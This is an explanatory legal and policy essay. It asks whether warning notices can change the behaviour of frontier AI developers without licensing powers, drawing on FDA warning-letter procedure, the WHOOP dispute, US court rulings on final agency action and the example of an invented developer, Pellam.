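# Whether warning notices to frontier AI developers can work without licensing

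## Warning notices, licences and recalls explained

A warning notice is a letter in which a regulator tells a named firm that it appears to be breaking the law and asks it to correct the problem. The letter does not order the firm to do anything. In the United States, the best-known letters of this kind come from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that oversees medicines, medical devices, tobacco products and most food. The FDA usually writes before it sues, and usually asks for a reply within fifteen working days. Many firms that get a letter will later need the FDA's approval, because nobody may sell a new drug in the United States without it.

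California and New York have passed laws that require the largest developers of frontier AI models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and the EU's AI Act puts duties on the makers of general-purpose models. None of these laws requires a developer to obtain a licence before it trains or releases a model. A regulator could still send a warning letter to a developer that broke the rules, but it is much less clear that the developer would act on it.

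### Frontier developers and their safety frameworks

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. California's Senate Bill 53, which has applied since January 2026, defines the term by computing power. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text. The law covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), including any later fine-tuning. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same number. Both states keep their heaviest duties for "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

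The figure of 10^26 operations is a rough proxy for danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) pointed out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that no research ties that particular figure to catastrophic risk. An earlier Californian bill used the same figure, and they noted that it would almost certainly have missed o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that beat many bigger ones at mathematics and coding. They would rather the law singled out companies, for instance by annual research spending. Either way, a regulator would be writing to a handful of companies it already knows, since Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten such firms in the United States.

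A safety framework is the published document in which a developer sets out how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Both states define catastrophic risk as the risk that a developer's model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than a billion dollars of property damage. A model could do this by helping someone make a biological weapon, for example, or by escaping its developer's control. The developer writes the framework itself. The states list topics it must cover, including outside testing, but let the developer decide how much to promise. A large developer that breaks its published framework violates the law, so a broken promise is an obvious subject for a warning notice. However, the developer may rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within thirty days.

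Pellam, an invented developer, promises in its framework that before each release, outside testers will spend four weeks trying to get help with a biological weapon from the new model. Then a competitor launches early, and Pellam puts its model on sale after six days of in-house tests. As far as anyone knows, the model has hurt nobody. A former employee tells the regulator about the broken promise.

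### The steps from guidance to recall

The mildest step a regulator can take is to publish guidance, which advises a whole industry on how the agency reads the law. The FDA includes a standard notice in its guidance documents, stating that they create no legally enforceable responsibilities and that "should" means only that the agency suggests or recommends something. Pellam's regulator might use guidance to advise developers to finish their promised tests before release. Pellam could ignore that advice, and the regulator would not yet have accused it of anything.

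In a warning notice addressed to Pellam, the regulator sets out the promise, the six days and the provision it thinks the company broke. It asks for a written answer, and for proof of correction or a plan for it, by a certain date, called the corrective deadline. The notice does not change the company's legal position. The FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual* (2024) describes the agency's warning letters as "informal and advisory" and explains that they do not commit it to taking enforcement action. The FDA therefore does not regard them as final, meaning its binding last word, and federal courts ordinarily will not review agency action that isn't final. So Pellam would struggle to get a federal judge to strike down such a letter. But the regulator cannot fine Pellam for ignoring the letter and can only pursue the original breach.

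Some statutes add a right to cure, which means the regulator cannot penalise a firm that corrects the violation within a set time after the notice. The letter can look the same as one sent without this right, but its deadline legally binds the regulator. If Pellam has thirty days and the testers it hires finish on day 28, it owes nothing for having sold an untested model in the meantime. One might object that this hardly cures the violation, since Pellam had promised to test before release. Neither California nor New York included a right to cure in its frontier AI law.

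A compliance order is a binding command rather than a request. For example, the regulator could order Pellam to complete the tests by 1 June, or to keep new customers off the model until it has. Disobeying the order is a new violation with its own penalties, regardless of how a court later rules on the original violation. The drawback for the regulator is that the company can usually challenge a binding order in court.

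A penalty takes money for what the firm has already done. In both California and New York, the attorney general has to sue to collect one from a firm that breaks its framework. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million in either state, and for each later one it stays at $1 million in California but rises to $3 million in New York. For a company just over the $500 million revenue line, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of a year's sales. Pellam could pay that and leave the untested model on sale, at the risk of a second suit. A fine can easily do less to change conduct than an order that costs the firm nothing if it obeys, so the legal force of a measure doesn't reliably indicate its practical effect.

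An injunction is a court order, so the regulator has to persuade a judge. The judge could tell Pellam to suspend the model until the testers are done, and a company that disobeys risks punishment for contempt. The chapter on court actions in the FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual* (2021), which covers injunctions, has a section on giving the firm adequate notice first. An earlier warning letter may therefore be useful when the regulator seeks an injunction, even if it seemed to have no force when it arrived.

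A recall is the removal of a product already in use. The FDA's definition also covers corrections, so a repair or a new label can be a recall even if the product stays with the customer, but it excludes minor violations that the agency would not take to court. The FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)* describes the ordinary recall as a voluntary action by manufacturers and distributors. Recall comes last in the order because of what happens to the product. A regulator that can force a recall has much more power than one that can only request it.

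The effect of recalling an AI model depends on where the model is. If Pellam runs it on its own servers, recall means switching it off, and customers lose access the same afternoon. Adding a safety filter while the model stays online would be a correction in the FDA's sense, not a removal. If Pellam has released the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone with a copy can keep running it. In February 2023, Meta announced a language model called LLaMA and gave its weights only to researchers who applied. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) reports that users had posted the weights on several websites within a week, against Meta's terms. Ordering Meta to recall the model would not have retrieved those copies.

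A regulator can combine or skip these steps. The FDA can take several enforcement actions at once, and it may skip the warning letter when a violation is flagrant or intentional, or could plausibly injure or kill someone. An AI regulator with the same policy might well decide that a developer's failure to run a bioweapons test is too serious for a warning letter.

### Registration, permission and approval

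People use "licensing" for at least three different controls, and Pellam's case comes out differently under each.

Registration means that a developer tells the government who it is, and it can look a lot like a licence. Under the RAISE Act, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. That office had opened registration by mid-November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). But the statement covers details such as names, addresses, major owners and contact people, and the New York State Senate text gives the office no power to reject a filing. A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year. Pellam would register, skip its tests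 and stay on the register. The regulator would at least know whom to write to, since each developer must name a person to receive the regulator's inquiries.

Permission to operate is a licence for the company, like the one a bank needs. The regulator decides whether Pellam is fit to train or sell frontier models, and can later withdraw the permission. Anderljung and colleagues, a large group from universities, think tanks and AI companies, suggested that a licence to develop might require good security against theft of the model and a risk assessment before each new training run. Pellam's six days would then count against it at renewal or in a hearing on whether to revoke the licence. The licence would not necessarily have stopped the release, just as a bank's licence does not require it to ask its supervisor before every loan.

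Approval of each model works like drug approval. Pellam would have to show the regulator its test results first, and if the rules called for four weeks of outside testing, the model would not ship. Of the three controls, only this one is built to catch the problem before customers get the model. It can still come too late for some harms. Anderljung and colleagues noted that, before release, thieves can steal a model and its developer can use it heavily in-house, so they also considered licences at the development stage.

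Approving models one by one also requires deciding what counts as a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan observed that the strongest AI systems now combine several models with other software, and that many of them perform better when given more computing time to work on a question. They raised this as an objection to laws whose coverage depends on a model's properties, rather than to approval specifically. The problem seems even worse for approval, because what the regulator examined in March may be only one part of what customers are using in May. Licensing the company avoids some of this problem but gives up the check before each release.

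Only permission and approval count as licensing, because only they let a government refuse in advance. Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk AI activities, where other approaches looked inadequate, and they worried in 2023 about burdening developers too early. California has adopted nothing close to licensing. An analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as taking "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

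### What a notice has to do without those powers

Suppose a regulator sends Pellam a warning notice before any enforcement. The notice is advisory and non-final, and it sets a deadline for correcting the problem. Does it change what Pellam does if the regulator controls neither entry to the market nor removal from it?

A regulator can have the power to exclude without the power to admit, though the two are easy to confuse because the FDA has a good deal of both. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which can bar people from serving as directors or officers of publicly traded companies, even though people don't need its authorisation to take such a post.

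Control of entry and control of removal would also give Pellam different reasons to comply. Under control of entry, if Pellam ignores a letter about its current model, the approval it wants for the next one in the autumn may stall. How much that worries the company depends on how soon it plans to release again. Control of removal threatens Pellam's current revenue, which should prompt a faster response. But removal does very little once the weights are out, and in that case only a check on entry would have worked. Judging by incentives alone, a regulator that can remove products but not block them would probably do fairly well with hosted models and badly with released weights. This is a guess, and evidence of how firms in other industries have responded to warning letters could easily overturn it.

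A regulator with neither power can still sue for a fine, if its statute provides for one, and publish the letter. Anderljung and colleagues expected public naming to be an important deterrent "when combined with other regulatory tools". In Pellam's case, the other tool might be a fine of 0.2 percent of revenue.

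## How an FDA warning letter works

The FDA can enforce its warning letters with much more than publicity and a small fine. But any regulator could copy the procedure for writing, answering and closing one. The agency publishes it in chapter 4 of its *Regulatory Procedures Manual*, last revised in July 2024.

The letter has two purposes. The first is to get the firm to comply voluntarily, which the FDA expects most firms to do once they are told about a violation. The second is to give prior notice, a record that the firm knew about the violation before the agency took further action. The manual gives the example of a violation serious enough to justify seizing the goods, but where the firm's stock is worth too little to meet the agency's threshold for a seizure. Officials can still send a letter, and if the firm does nothing, the letter will document the warning in any later case.

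### Deciding whether to send a letter

Officials should consider three things before they send a warning letter:

- whether they have evidence of a violation that could lead to enforcement if the firm doesn't correct it promptly
- whether the violation is significant enough, and a letter would fit the agency's policy
- whether they can reasonably expect the firm to correct the problem promptly.

For lesser violations, the FDA can send an "untitled letter," which contains no threat of enforcement and does not require the agency to follow up.

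A firm that has already fixed the problem will usually not get a warning letter. Officials instead write back to say they are relying on the correction, and may add that they could act without further notice if the violation returns. A firm that has only promised or partly made a fix may well get a warning letter. The FDA reasons that the letter makes top management understand how serious the violations are and commit enough resources to correcting them. In these cases officials consider the firm's record, the risk from the product, whether the firm knew about the problem and left it alone, and whether it has sent documents to support its claims.

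The FDA has no general legal duty to warn anyone, although a statute does require written notice to makers of defective radiation-emitting electronics. Besides violations that are flagrant, intentional or reasonably likely to injure or kill someone, the manual gives three examples of situations in which the agency may skip the letter:

- The firm has a history of similar violations, and the FDA has notified it of them before.
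- Someone has wilfully lied to the government, which is a felony that nobody can take back afterwards.
- The firm has had adequate notice in some other way, and the violation continues.

Up to three offices work on a letter. The office that gathered the evidence has fifteen working days to recommend one. On many subjects a specialist centre, such as the one for medical devices, must also agree, and it has another fifteen. The agency's lawyers, the Office of Chief Counsel, get fifteen more for certain letters, including any that raise a "novel, controversial, or sensitive legal issue" and any to a firm that denies its product is a medical device. If all three offices take all their time, the letter takes nine weeks. An AI regulator that copied the rule on novel issues would probably have to send nearly all its early letters to its lawyers.

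### Contents and the fifteen-day deadline

The FDA addresses the letter to the highest official it knows of in the company. The agency describes the violation in enough detail for the firm to correct it, cites the section of the law, and gives the dates of any inspection. If the firm has already answered the inspectors, the agency says whether that answer looks adequate. It also warns that it may take regulatory or legal action if the firm doesn't address the problem. In some letters, it adds that the violation could affect federal contracts, export certificates or pending product approvals.

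In most letters, the FDA also invites the firm to explain why it thinks it has not broken the law. The FDA's public page *About Warning and Close-Out Letters* describes the same opportunity and notes that later exchanges may change the regulatory status of the issues. By inviting a response, the FDA leaves itself room to change its position, which bears on whether a court will treat the letter as final.

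A firm has fifteen working days, or about three weeks, from receiving the letter to reply. In its reply, the firm should list each corrective step it has taken or will take, say when it will finish, explain any delay and include documents that prove the corrections. The deadline is therefore mainly for replying. A firm that needs six months to rebuild a production line can take that long if it explains why and gives the FDA a timetable.

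The manual gives fifteen days as the usual period, and officials can set a different one but rarely do. Walsh, Kim and Petrikovsky (2025), in *You've Got Mail, and Twice the Time to Respond!*, reviewed about 200 letters that the FDA's device centre had sent over five years and found only two that allowed thirty business days. The FDA sent these two on 30 September and 7 October 2025, to FC Company and Dongguan Rainbow Tech, over failures in their quality systems. Walsh and her co-authors saw nothing unusual in the violations. They wondered whether the longer period was a mistake, since the agency had lost many senior staff that year and a government shutdown was beginning.

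### From reply to close-out

The office that sent the letter evaluates the reply. If the reply is inadequate or never comes, the office should begin whatever follow-up is needed to get the violation corrected. If the reply looks adequate, the office checks that the firm has kept its commitments, usually through a new inspection soon after the firm's promised completion date.

The FDA issues a close-out letter only after the firm has made the corrections, not just promised them, and the agency has verified them without finding other significant violations. If a drug maker replies on the tenth day with a signed contract for new air filters and an installation date in March, that might well hold off enforcement, but the warning letter stays open until the FDA confirms that the filters are in place and solve the problem. The agency can verify corrections without an inspection if it has other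 reliable information. Once the FDA office has what it needs to decide, it should issue the close-out letter within 65 working days.

Even when the FDA closes out a warning letter, it commits itself to little. In its model close-out letter, the agency tells the firm that "it appears that you have addressed" the violations and that future inspections will test whether the corrections last. If they don't, the FDA may take enforcement action without another warning.

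The FDA can never close some warning letters, because the violation cannot be corrected. Pellam's broken promise to test before release looks like such a violation. Under the FDA's rule, a letter about it might stay open permanently, even if Pellam did everything the regulator could still ask.

Under the manual, the FDA should not normally send a second letter to the same firm for the same or similar violations. The firm already has notice, so a second letter would add little to the record, and it would suggest to other firms that they can safely miss the first deadline. Officials should consider enforcement instead, and they can call the firm's managers to a meeting first, which counts as further notice. The manual allows a second letter in some cases, such as when the products, violations or responsible people are different, or when letters to several plants may help correct a company-wide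 problem. A regulator with few other powers would find this rule hard to follow, because another letter might be its only option.

The FDA treats corrections on a website with caution because a firm can quickly delete a claim and restore it. Officials look for signs of sustained compliance, and they may refuse a close-out if the firm has only changed its site. They may also have nowhere to inspect, since some online sellers have no physical premises. A firm that removes a claim before the FDA sends a warning letter may still receive one. Officials should send the letter as soon as possible after they last saw the claim and include that date. Hosted AI models would pose a similar problem, since a developer could add a safety filter to satisfy a regulator and later switch it off without anyone outside noticing.

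### How practice differs from the manual

*Inside Warning Letters*, an October 2025 article by Li and Gibbs for the Food and Drug Law Institute, analysed 3,678 letters that the FDA had issued since January 2020. On average, a letter was issued 124 days after the end of an inspection or other review. That is a few days longer than the overall goal of four months in the FDA's manual, which is meant to ensure that the evidence is still current. Li and Gibbs called the average inconsistent with the manual because they expected a letter within about thirty working days, but they counted only the first two stages of review.

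A warning letter can follow an inspection or a review of a company's websites, labels or promotional material. Hartmann and Oestreich (2026), in *Trends In FDA FY 2025 Warning Letters*, counted 303 letters about drugs and biological products in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 190 the year before. Of these, 143 came from such reviews and 135 from inspections. The FDA can also issue many letters at once. It issued 68 on 9 September 2025, the day President Trump signed a memorandum on misleading drug advertising. The previous record for a single day was 29, according to Li and Gibbs.

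This is fairly encouraging for an AI regulator without inspectors, which could compare a developer's published safety framework with its public statements about releases. But such a regulator would have missed Pellam's six days of testing if the former employee had kept quiet.

The FDA posts its warning letters online and does not take them down unless it rescinds or amends them. A firm can ask the agency to post its reply too, though the FDA may refuse if the reply would probably mislead the public about a product's safety. The FDA's list, *Warning Letters*, has columns for the reply and the close-out letter, and a note that later dealings may have changed the status of a case.

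Li and Gibbs found that the FDA took an average of 19 days to post a warning letter online. The firm has about three weeks to reply, so most of that time has typically passed before the public can see the letter. The delay varies widely, and a long one postpones any pressure from publicity. One device company's letter went online 355 days after the FDA issued it.

The largest gap is at the end of the process, where only 431 of the 3,678 letters (11.7 percent) had a close-out letter. Those took an average of 486 days. The share was 17.8 percent in 2011. Li and Gibbs blamed firms that never complete their corrections and the agency's staff shortage, and they expected that most open letters would never be closed.

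The 11.7 percent figure is best read as a minimum, and the true rate of correction could be far higher. The count includes recent letters that the FDA had not had time to close, and presumably also letters about violations that nobody can correct. Other firms may have fixed everything but never had a visit to confirm it. The low rate still weakens one incentive to correct violations, because a firm that spends heavily on corrections the FDA never checks looks the same on the public list as a firm that ignored its letter. A regulator of five to ten frontier developers should be able to check every reply if it has the technical staff.

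### WHOOP's blood pressure feature

WHOOP makes a fitness band without a screen. In 2025 it introduced Blood Pressure Insights, a software feature that estimates the wearer's blood pressure each morning from heart rate and blood flow during sleep. The user calibrates it once with an ordinary cuff. WHOOP had no FDA clearance or approval for the feature and believed that it needed none, for reasons it set out in a letter to the agency on 2 June. During two calls in May, it had told FDA staff that it intended to keep selling the feature.

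The FDA then sent a warning letter, *WHOOP, Inc* (2025), to the chief executive, Will Ahmed, on 14 July. The letter followed the manual closely. The FDA said it had last reviewed WHOOP's website on 28 May, cited the sections of the law, and listed seizure, injunction and civil penalties as possible consequences. It asked for a reply within fifteen business days and invited WHOOP to argue back. The letter was online within a day, which Li and Gibbs noted was unusual.

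The dispute was about whether the feature was a medical device. WHOOP relied on a legal exclusion for software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The FDA answered that a blood pressure estimate is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, whatever disclaimers come with it. It pointed to the feature's colour-coded gauge and the phrase "medical-grade" on the company's website, and it had evidence that some people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension. It warned that a falsely low reading could lead someone to delay treatment, which could result in stroke or premature death.

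If the FDA believed that, it could arguably have skipped the letter under its exception for a reasonable possibility of injury or death. It is also hard to see why officials expected prompt correction from a company that had just refused it. They may have thought a public letter would succeed where two calls had failed, or they may have wanted the prior notice on record. *Blood Pressure Rising* (Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger, 2025) called the letter "an aggressive approach" and pointed out that less than a month earlier the health secretary, whose department includes the FDA, had told a congressional committee that he wanted all Americans to use wearables.

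WHOOP refused publicly, and its press release, *We Stand By Our Blood Pressure Insights Feature*, repeated the legal argument and stressed that the app tells members not to use the feature for medical decisions. In a separate statement to members, WHOOP said that it had checked its estimates against clinical readings and that the FDA had not questioned their accuracy. In its letter, the FDA described the harm a wrong reading could do but did not allege that WHOOP's readings were wrong. However, premarket review exists partly so that the FDA can check accuracy for itself, and WHOOP had not submitted the feature for review.

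If the emailed letter arrived the day it was sent, Whoop's reply was due on 4 August. On 14 August, Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025) reported that the company would not disable the feature. SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature* reported that it stayed available while Whoop and the FDA talked.

On 6 January 2026 the FDA updated its guidance on low-risk wellness products and stopped insisting that blood pressure estimates offered for wellness purposes meet the rules for medical devices. The law firm Blank Rome's commentary, *FDA Loosens the Reins on Wearable Tech*, described the update as unexpected and as a step back from the position in the WHOOP letter. MedTech Dive reported that many experts on medical technology had thought the agency would keep its position.

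The FDA issued the close-out letter, *WHOOP, Inc* (2026), on 17 June 2026, 338 days after the warning. It wrote that it "does not intend to enforce" the device requirements against the modified feature, because WHOOP had changed the product and its labelling in response to the warning letter and because the agency had new guidance. Under the manual's model, it would have written that WHOOP appeared to have addressed the violations.

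The warning letter did lead to changes, but the FDA did not describe them in the close-out letter, so it is hard to know whether they were substantial or cosmetic. WHOOP kept the feature on sale for all 338 days and never had to get the authorisation the FDA had said it needed. Ahmed said afterwards that many experts had advised him that removing the feature was the only way forward.

WHOOP also had reasons to stay on good terms with the FDA. The agency had already cleared its heart-monitoring feature, and Ahmed said the company planned to sell more regulated products. The FDA's control over those products did not make WHOOP withdraw this one. WHOOP may have refused because it thought it had the better legal argument, and a firm that knew it was in the wrong might have withdrawn its product.

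## When a warning notice can be challenged in court

WHOOP responded to its warning letter by arguing with the FDA and keeping its product on sale. If it had asked a federal judge to strike down the letter, it would probably have lost, because federal courts have long treated FDA warning letters as non-final. But judges have let firms sue over letters from other agencies, and in May 2026 an appeals court did so for letters much like warning letters. An AI regulator that doesn't want to defend every letter in court needs to know why courts treated those letters differently.

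### The test in Bennett v. Spear

People usually sue federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), a 1946 law that allows suits over "final agency action". In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court set two conditions for finality. The agency must have completed its decision-making, so a tentative or intermediate step is not enough. The action must also settle someone's rights or obligations, or have legal consequences.

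The document in that case looked advisory. The Fish and Wildlife Service had given another federal agency its opinion on how an irrigation project would affect two endangered fish species, and had proposed minimum water levels for certain reservoirs. Ranchers and irrigation districts sued because they stood to lose water. The agency running the project was free to ignore the opinion. But the law let it harm some of the fish if it met the opinion's conditions, and its employees risked fines and even prison if it didn't. The Court held that the opinion was final because it changed the legal position of the agency that received it. A regulator therefore can't keep a document out of court just by calling it advice.

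### Ear candles and an Idaho wetland

In February 2010 the FDA sent warning letters to fifteen makers and distributors of ear candles, which are hollow tubes of wax-soaked fabric that users place in an ear and light at the other end. The agency wrote that the candles appeared to be meant for treating conditions such as allergies, headaches, colds and ear infections, which would make them medical devices, and that the firms had no approval to sell them. It had received reports of burns and ruptured eardrums. It asked the firms to stop selling the candles and warned that it might take regulatory action if they didn't correct the problem.

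Representatives of one company met FDA officials that March. By their account, a senior official told them the agency did not intend to approve any ear candles, but ended the meeting by promising to evaluate the company's response and then decide what to do. The company never sent a response and instead joined other firms in a lawsuit arguing that the FDA had effectively outlawed their product.

In *Holistic Candlers and Consumers Association v. Food & Drug Administration* (2012), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many cases against agencies, upheld the dismissal of the suit. Judge Garland found that the letters met neither condition. The FDA had not finished deciding, since it had told the firms how to apply for approval and said it would evaluate what they submitted. The letters also had no legal consequences, because they did not compel the firms or the FDA to do anything.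 Garland relied on the FDA's manual as well as the letters, so the agency's description of its letters as informal helped to defeat the challenge. The firms objected that they might later have to pay to defend themselves against enforcement. Garland called that a practical consequence, which does not make a letter final.

Other courts had reached the same result. *FDA Warning Letters Not Final Agency Action* (Guggenheim, 2021), a legal memo for a supplement makers' trade group, lists several of these rulings. When the ear candle firms asked the Supreme Court to take their case, the FDA pointed out that most warning letters do not lead to enforcement. In the 2011 fiscal year, it had issued 1,720 letters and pursued only 15 seizures and 16 injunctions. The Court declined to hear the case.

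A compliance order is different. Michael and Chantell Sackett owned two-thirds of an acre near a lake in Idaho and covered part of it with dirt and rock to build a house. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) concluded that the lot contained protected wetlands and ordered the couple to restore the land immediately and give its staff access to the site and their records. The maximum penalty for the original violation was $37,500 a day, which the government said doubled to $75,000 if they disobeyed the order. The EPA refused the Sacketts' request for a hearing.

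In *Sackett v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that the EPA's order was final. The order legally required the Sacketts to restore the land, exposed them to doubled penalties, and made it much harder for them to get a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers. They also had no right to further review within the EPA. The agency had invited them to discuss the order informally and point out mistakes, but the Court held that the possibility of the agency changing its mind did not make the order tentative. The FDA's similar invitation to the ear candle firms was stronger evidence that its position was tentative, because the agency still had to decide whether they could sell their product.

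### Letters with penalties attached

Some letters don't order a firm to do anything but expose it to larger penalties if it carries on. Drug makers that take part in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, pay rebates to the states and every quarter report the prices used to calculate them. In 2014, Ipsen got approval for a new version of one of its drugs and claimed a new baseline price, which would presumably have reduced its rebates. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees the programme, replied that Ipsen must go back to the old baseline. In a second letter, CMS said that this was not a final agency action or even an initial determination.

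In *Ipsen Biopharmaceuticals, Inc. v. Azar*, Judge Henderson (2019) held for the D.C. Circuit that the letters were final despite that disclaimer. CMS did not dispute that it had finished deciding, so the remaining question was whether the letters had legal consequences. The law allows a penalty of up to $100,000 for each item of false information that a drug maker "knowingly" provides. After the letters, Ipsen could hardly plead ignorance, and each new quarterly report increased its possible penalties without further action by CMS. Henderson also relied on the facts that Ipsen could not appeal within the agency and that CMS had applied the law to Ipsen's own drug rather than explaining it in general terms.

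Her reasoning creates a problem for regulators that send warning letters partly to record that a firm knew about a violation. If the penalty depends on knowledge, that record can itself be a legal consequence. Michelle Yeary, writing in December 2019 on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and device makers, thought the letters in *Ipsen* were uncomfortably similar to FDA warning letters, which those lawyers argue are too tentative for injured patients to use against a company in court. She doubted that the decision was right and expected to look for differences between the two schemes. One difference is that a company can break the basic rules of US food and drug law without knowing it, so a letter adds less to its liability. If lawmakers made penalties for AI developers depend on knowledge, the regulator's letters would probably be easier to challenge.

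### Fireworks, and a way around the rule

Firms can also lose a good deal of money over a letter that courts won't review. Between 2014 and 2018, staff of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission tested fireworks imported by Jake's Fireworks. About a third of the samples appeared to be dangerously overloaded with explosive. The staff asked the company not to distribute those lots and to destroy its stock, and in some notices they wrote that it must do so within 90 days. The company said that more than $2.6 million worth of fireworks had gone unsold because it feared penalties.

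Judge Motz (2024), in *Jake's Fireworks Inc. v. United States Consumer Product Safety Commission*, held for the Fourth Circuit that the notices were non-final, mainly because the agency's staff had written them. Only the commissioners can decide that goods are banned or start enforcement, and the staff's view doesn't bind them. She treated the 90-day deadline as advisory, since it applied only if the importer chose to destroy the goods. The staff had refused the importer a hearing, just as the EPA had refused the Sacketts, but the commissioners had not yet considered the matter. This is hard on the importer, because the staff's letter was enough to stop the sales without the commissioners having to vote.

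Hybrid Pharma, which prepares drugs for hospitals and clinical trials, found another way into court. The FDA had sent it warning letters in 2018 and 2022. In August 2023, the company asked the FDA to withdraw both letters by filing a citizen petition, a formal request that anyone can make for the agency to take or reverse an action. The FDA refused in September 2024. It accepts that firms can sue over its answers to petitions, but it argued that Hybrid Pharma could not use the answer to challenge the letters.

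In January 2026, Judge Melissa Damian of the Southern District of Florida rejected that argument in *Hybrid Pharma LLC v. Food and Drug Administration*. She held that the FDA's refusal to withdraw the letters was final and let the suit continue. Because she was ruling on a motion to dismiss, she had to assume that the company's allegations were true. The company claimed that the letters had led Yale University to cancel orders for a clinical trial and Washington State to refuse it a licence. She did not decide whether the FDA had been wrong to send the letters.

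Dickos (2026), in *Can a Citizen Petition Denial Turn a Warning Letter Into Final Agency Action?*, called this decision the first of its kind and thought it could mean either that the refusal made the letters final or that it only let the court examine them in a suit over the refusal. Either way, the route is slow, since Hybrid Pharma waited more than a year for its answer and, according to Dickos, had to sue the FDA over the delay.

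An AI regulator would struggle to prevent this kind of challenge. Letting developers formally request the withdrawal of a notice might make each refusal reviewable. But if developers had nowhere to appeal, a court could treat that as a reason to consider the notice final, as Henderson did.

### Brake Plus and the customers

Brake Plus NWA and Williams & Lake sell an electronic module that makes a car's centre brake light pulse four times before it stays on. They sell only to dealers, who install it. A federal safety standard requires brake lights to be "steady burning" but doesn't define the phrase.

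In February 2019, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) told Williams & Lake that it was investigating. In July 2023, the agency's acting chief counsel wrote to Williams & Lake and Brake Plus that the modules made brake lights violate federal law. As far as the record shows, NHTSA had not contacted Brake Plus before. The agency demanded customer lists so that it could warn the dealers, and threatened penalties of up to $26,315 a day if it didn't get them. A dealer that knowingly makes a required safety feature inoperative risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per installation.

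In *Brake Plus NWA, Inc. v. United States Department of Transportation*, Judge Grasz (2026) wrote for a 2–1 majority of the Eighth Circuit that the letters were final. All three judges agreed that NHTSA had finished deciding. Its chief counsel has authority to interpret the law for the agency, the investigation had lasted more than four years, and the conclusion was unqualified.

The judges split over legal consequences. The majority reasoned that NHTSA had applied its reading of the standard to a particular product, which resembles a ruling in an individual case. It also considered what would happen once NHTSA wrote to the dealers, who would have to stop installing the modules or risk a penalty of nearly $30,000 per installation. The agency could then use its letter as evidence that they had known. In practice, that would ban the modules and ruin the distributors' business.

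Judge Kobes dissented. Nobody disputed that the distributors could keep selling the modules as they had for years. If dealers stopped buying, it would be because of letters that NHTSA had not yet sent. Even then, he argued, losing customers is a practical consequence, not a legal one. He also pointed out that agencies often apply the law to particular facts without taking final action, for example when the federal employment commission tells a company that it has unlawfully discriminated.

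Kobes has a point, since most published warning letters would be open to challenge if lost sales were enough. But NHTSA was threatening the dealers with legal penalties, which is more than bad publicity. A reasonable compromise would be to count lost customers only when the agency threatens the customers themselves. The majority went further and also relied on the fact that the agency had applied the law to specific facts, which the FDA does in nearly every warning letter. Regulatory Oversight's *Eighth Circuit's Pragmatic Approach to Final Agency Action* (2026), a law firm's commentary, expected the ruling to affect letters from the EPA, the FDA and the workplace safety regulator. The FDA could still reply that it had not finished deciding when it wrote, and that alone would defeat a suit.

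### Three drafts of a notice to Pellam

On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in a public post that, effective immediately, no company doing business with the US military could do any business with the AI developer Anthropic. The government later conceded that no statute allowed this, and argued that the court should not take him literally. In *Anthropic v. DoW* (2026), Judge Rita Lin held that the ban was final because the head of the department had issued it in unqualified terms and the department could enforce it by quietly declining to sign contracts with firms that disobeyed. She found it a "close call" whether his instruction to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk was also final on its own, and left that question open.

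The table sets out the features that have mattered in these cases.

| Feature | Points away from finality | Points towards finality | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Staff who can't bind the agency | The agency's head, or an official with authority to decide | *Jake's Fireworks*, *Anthropic v. DoW*, *Brake Plus* |
| Wording | The firm "appears" to have broken the law | The firm has broken the law | *Holistic Candlers*, *Brake Plus* |
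| Investigation | The agency still wants information | The agency has finished a long investigation | *Holistic Candlers*, *Brake Plus* |
| Law and facts | A general account of the law | A conclusion about the firm's own product or reports | *Ipsen*, *Brake Plus* |
| Penalties | The same with or without the notice | Higher, or easier to impose, after the notice | *Sackett*, *Ipsen* |
| Customers | They may lose confidence in the product | They face penalties for using it | *Brake Plus* |

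The length of the investigation is probably the weakest of these, because the fireworks samples also came from a four-year period and the notices were still not final.

Suppose Congress creates a federal AI office that can sue developers for breaking their safety frameworks, with higher penalties for knowing violations. The office wants to write to Pellam about its early release.

In the mildest draft, a staff examiner writes that Pellam appears to have skipped the promised tests. She asks for a reply within fifteen working days and says the office will consider the reply before deciding whether Pellam broke the law. This notice is almost certainly non-final, and Pellam can dispute it in its reply.

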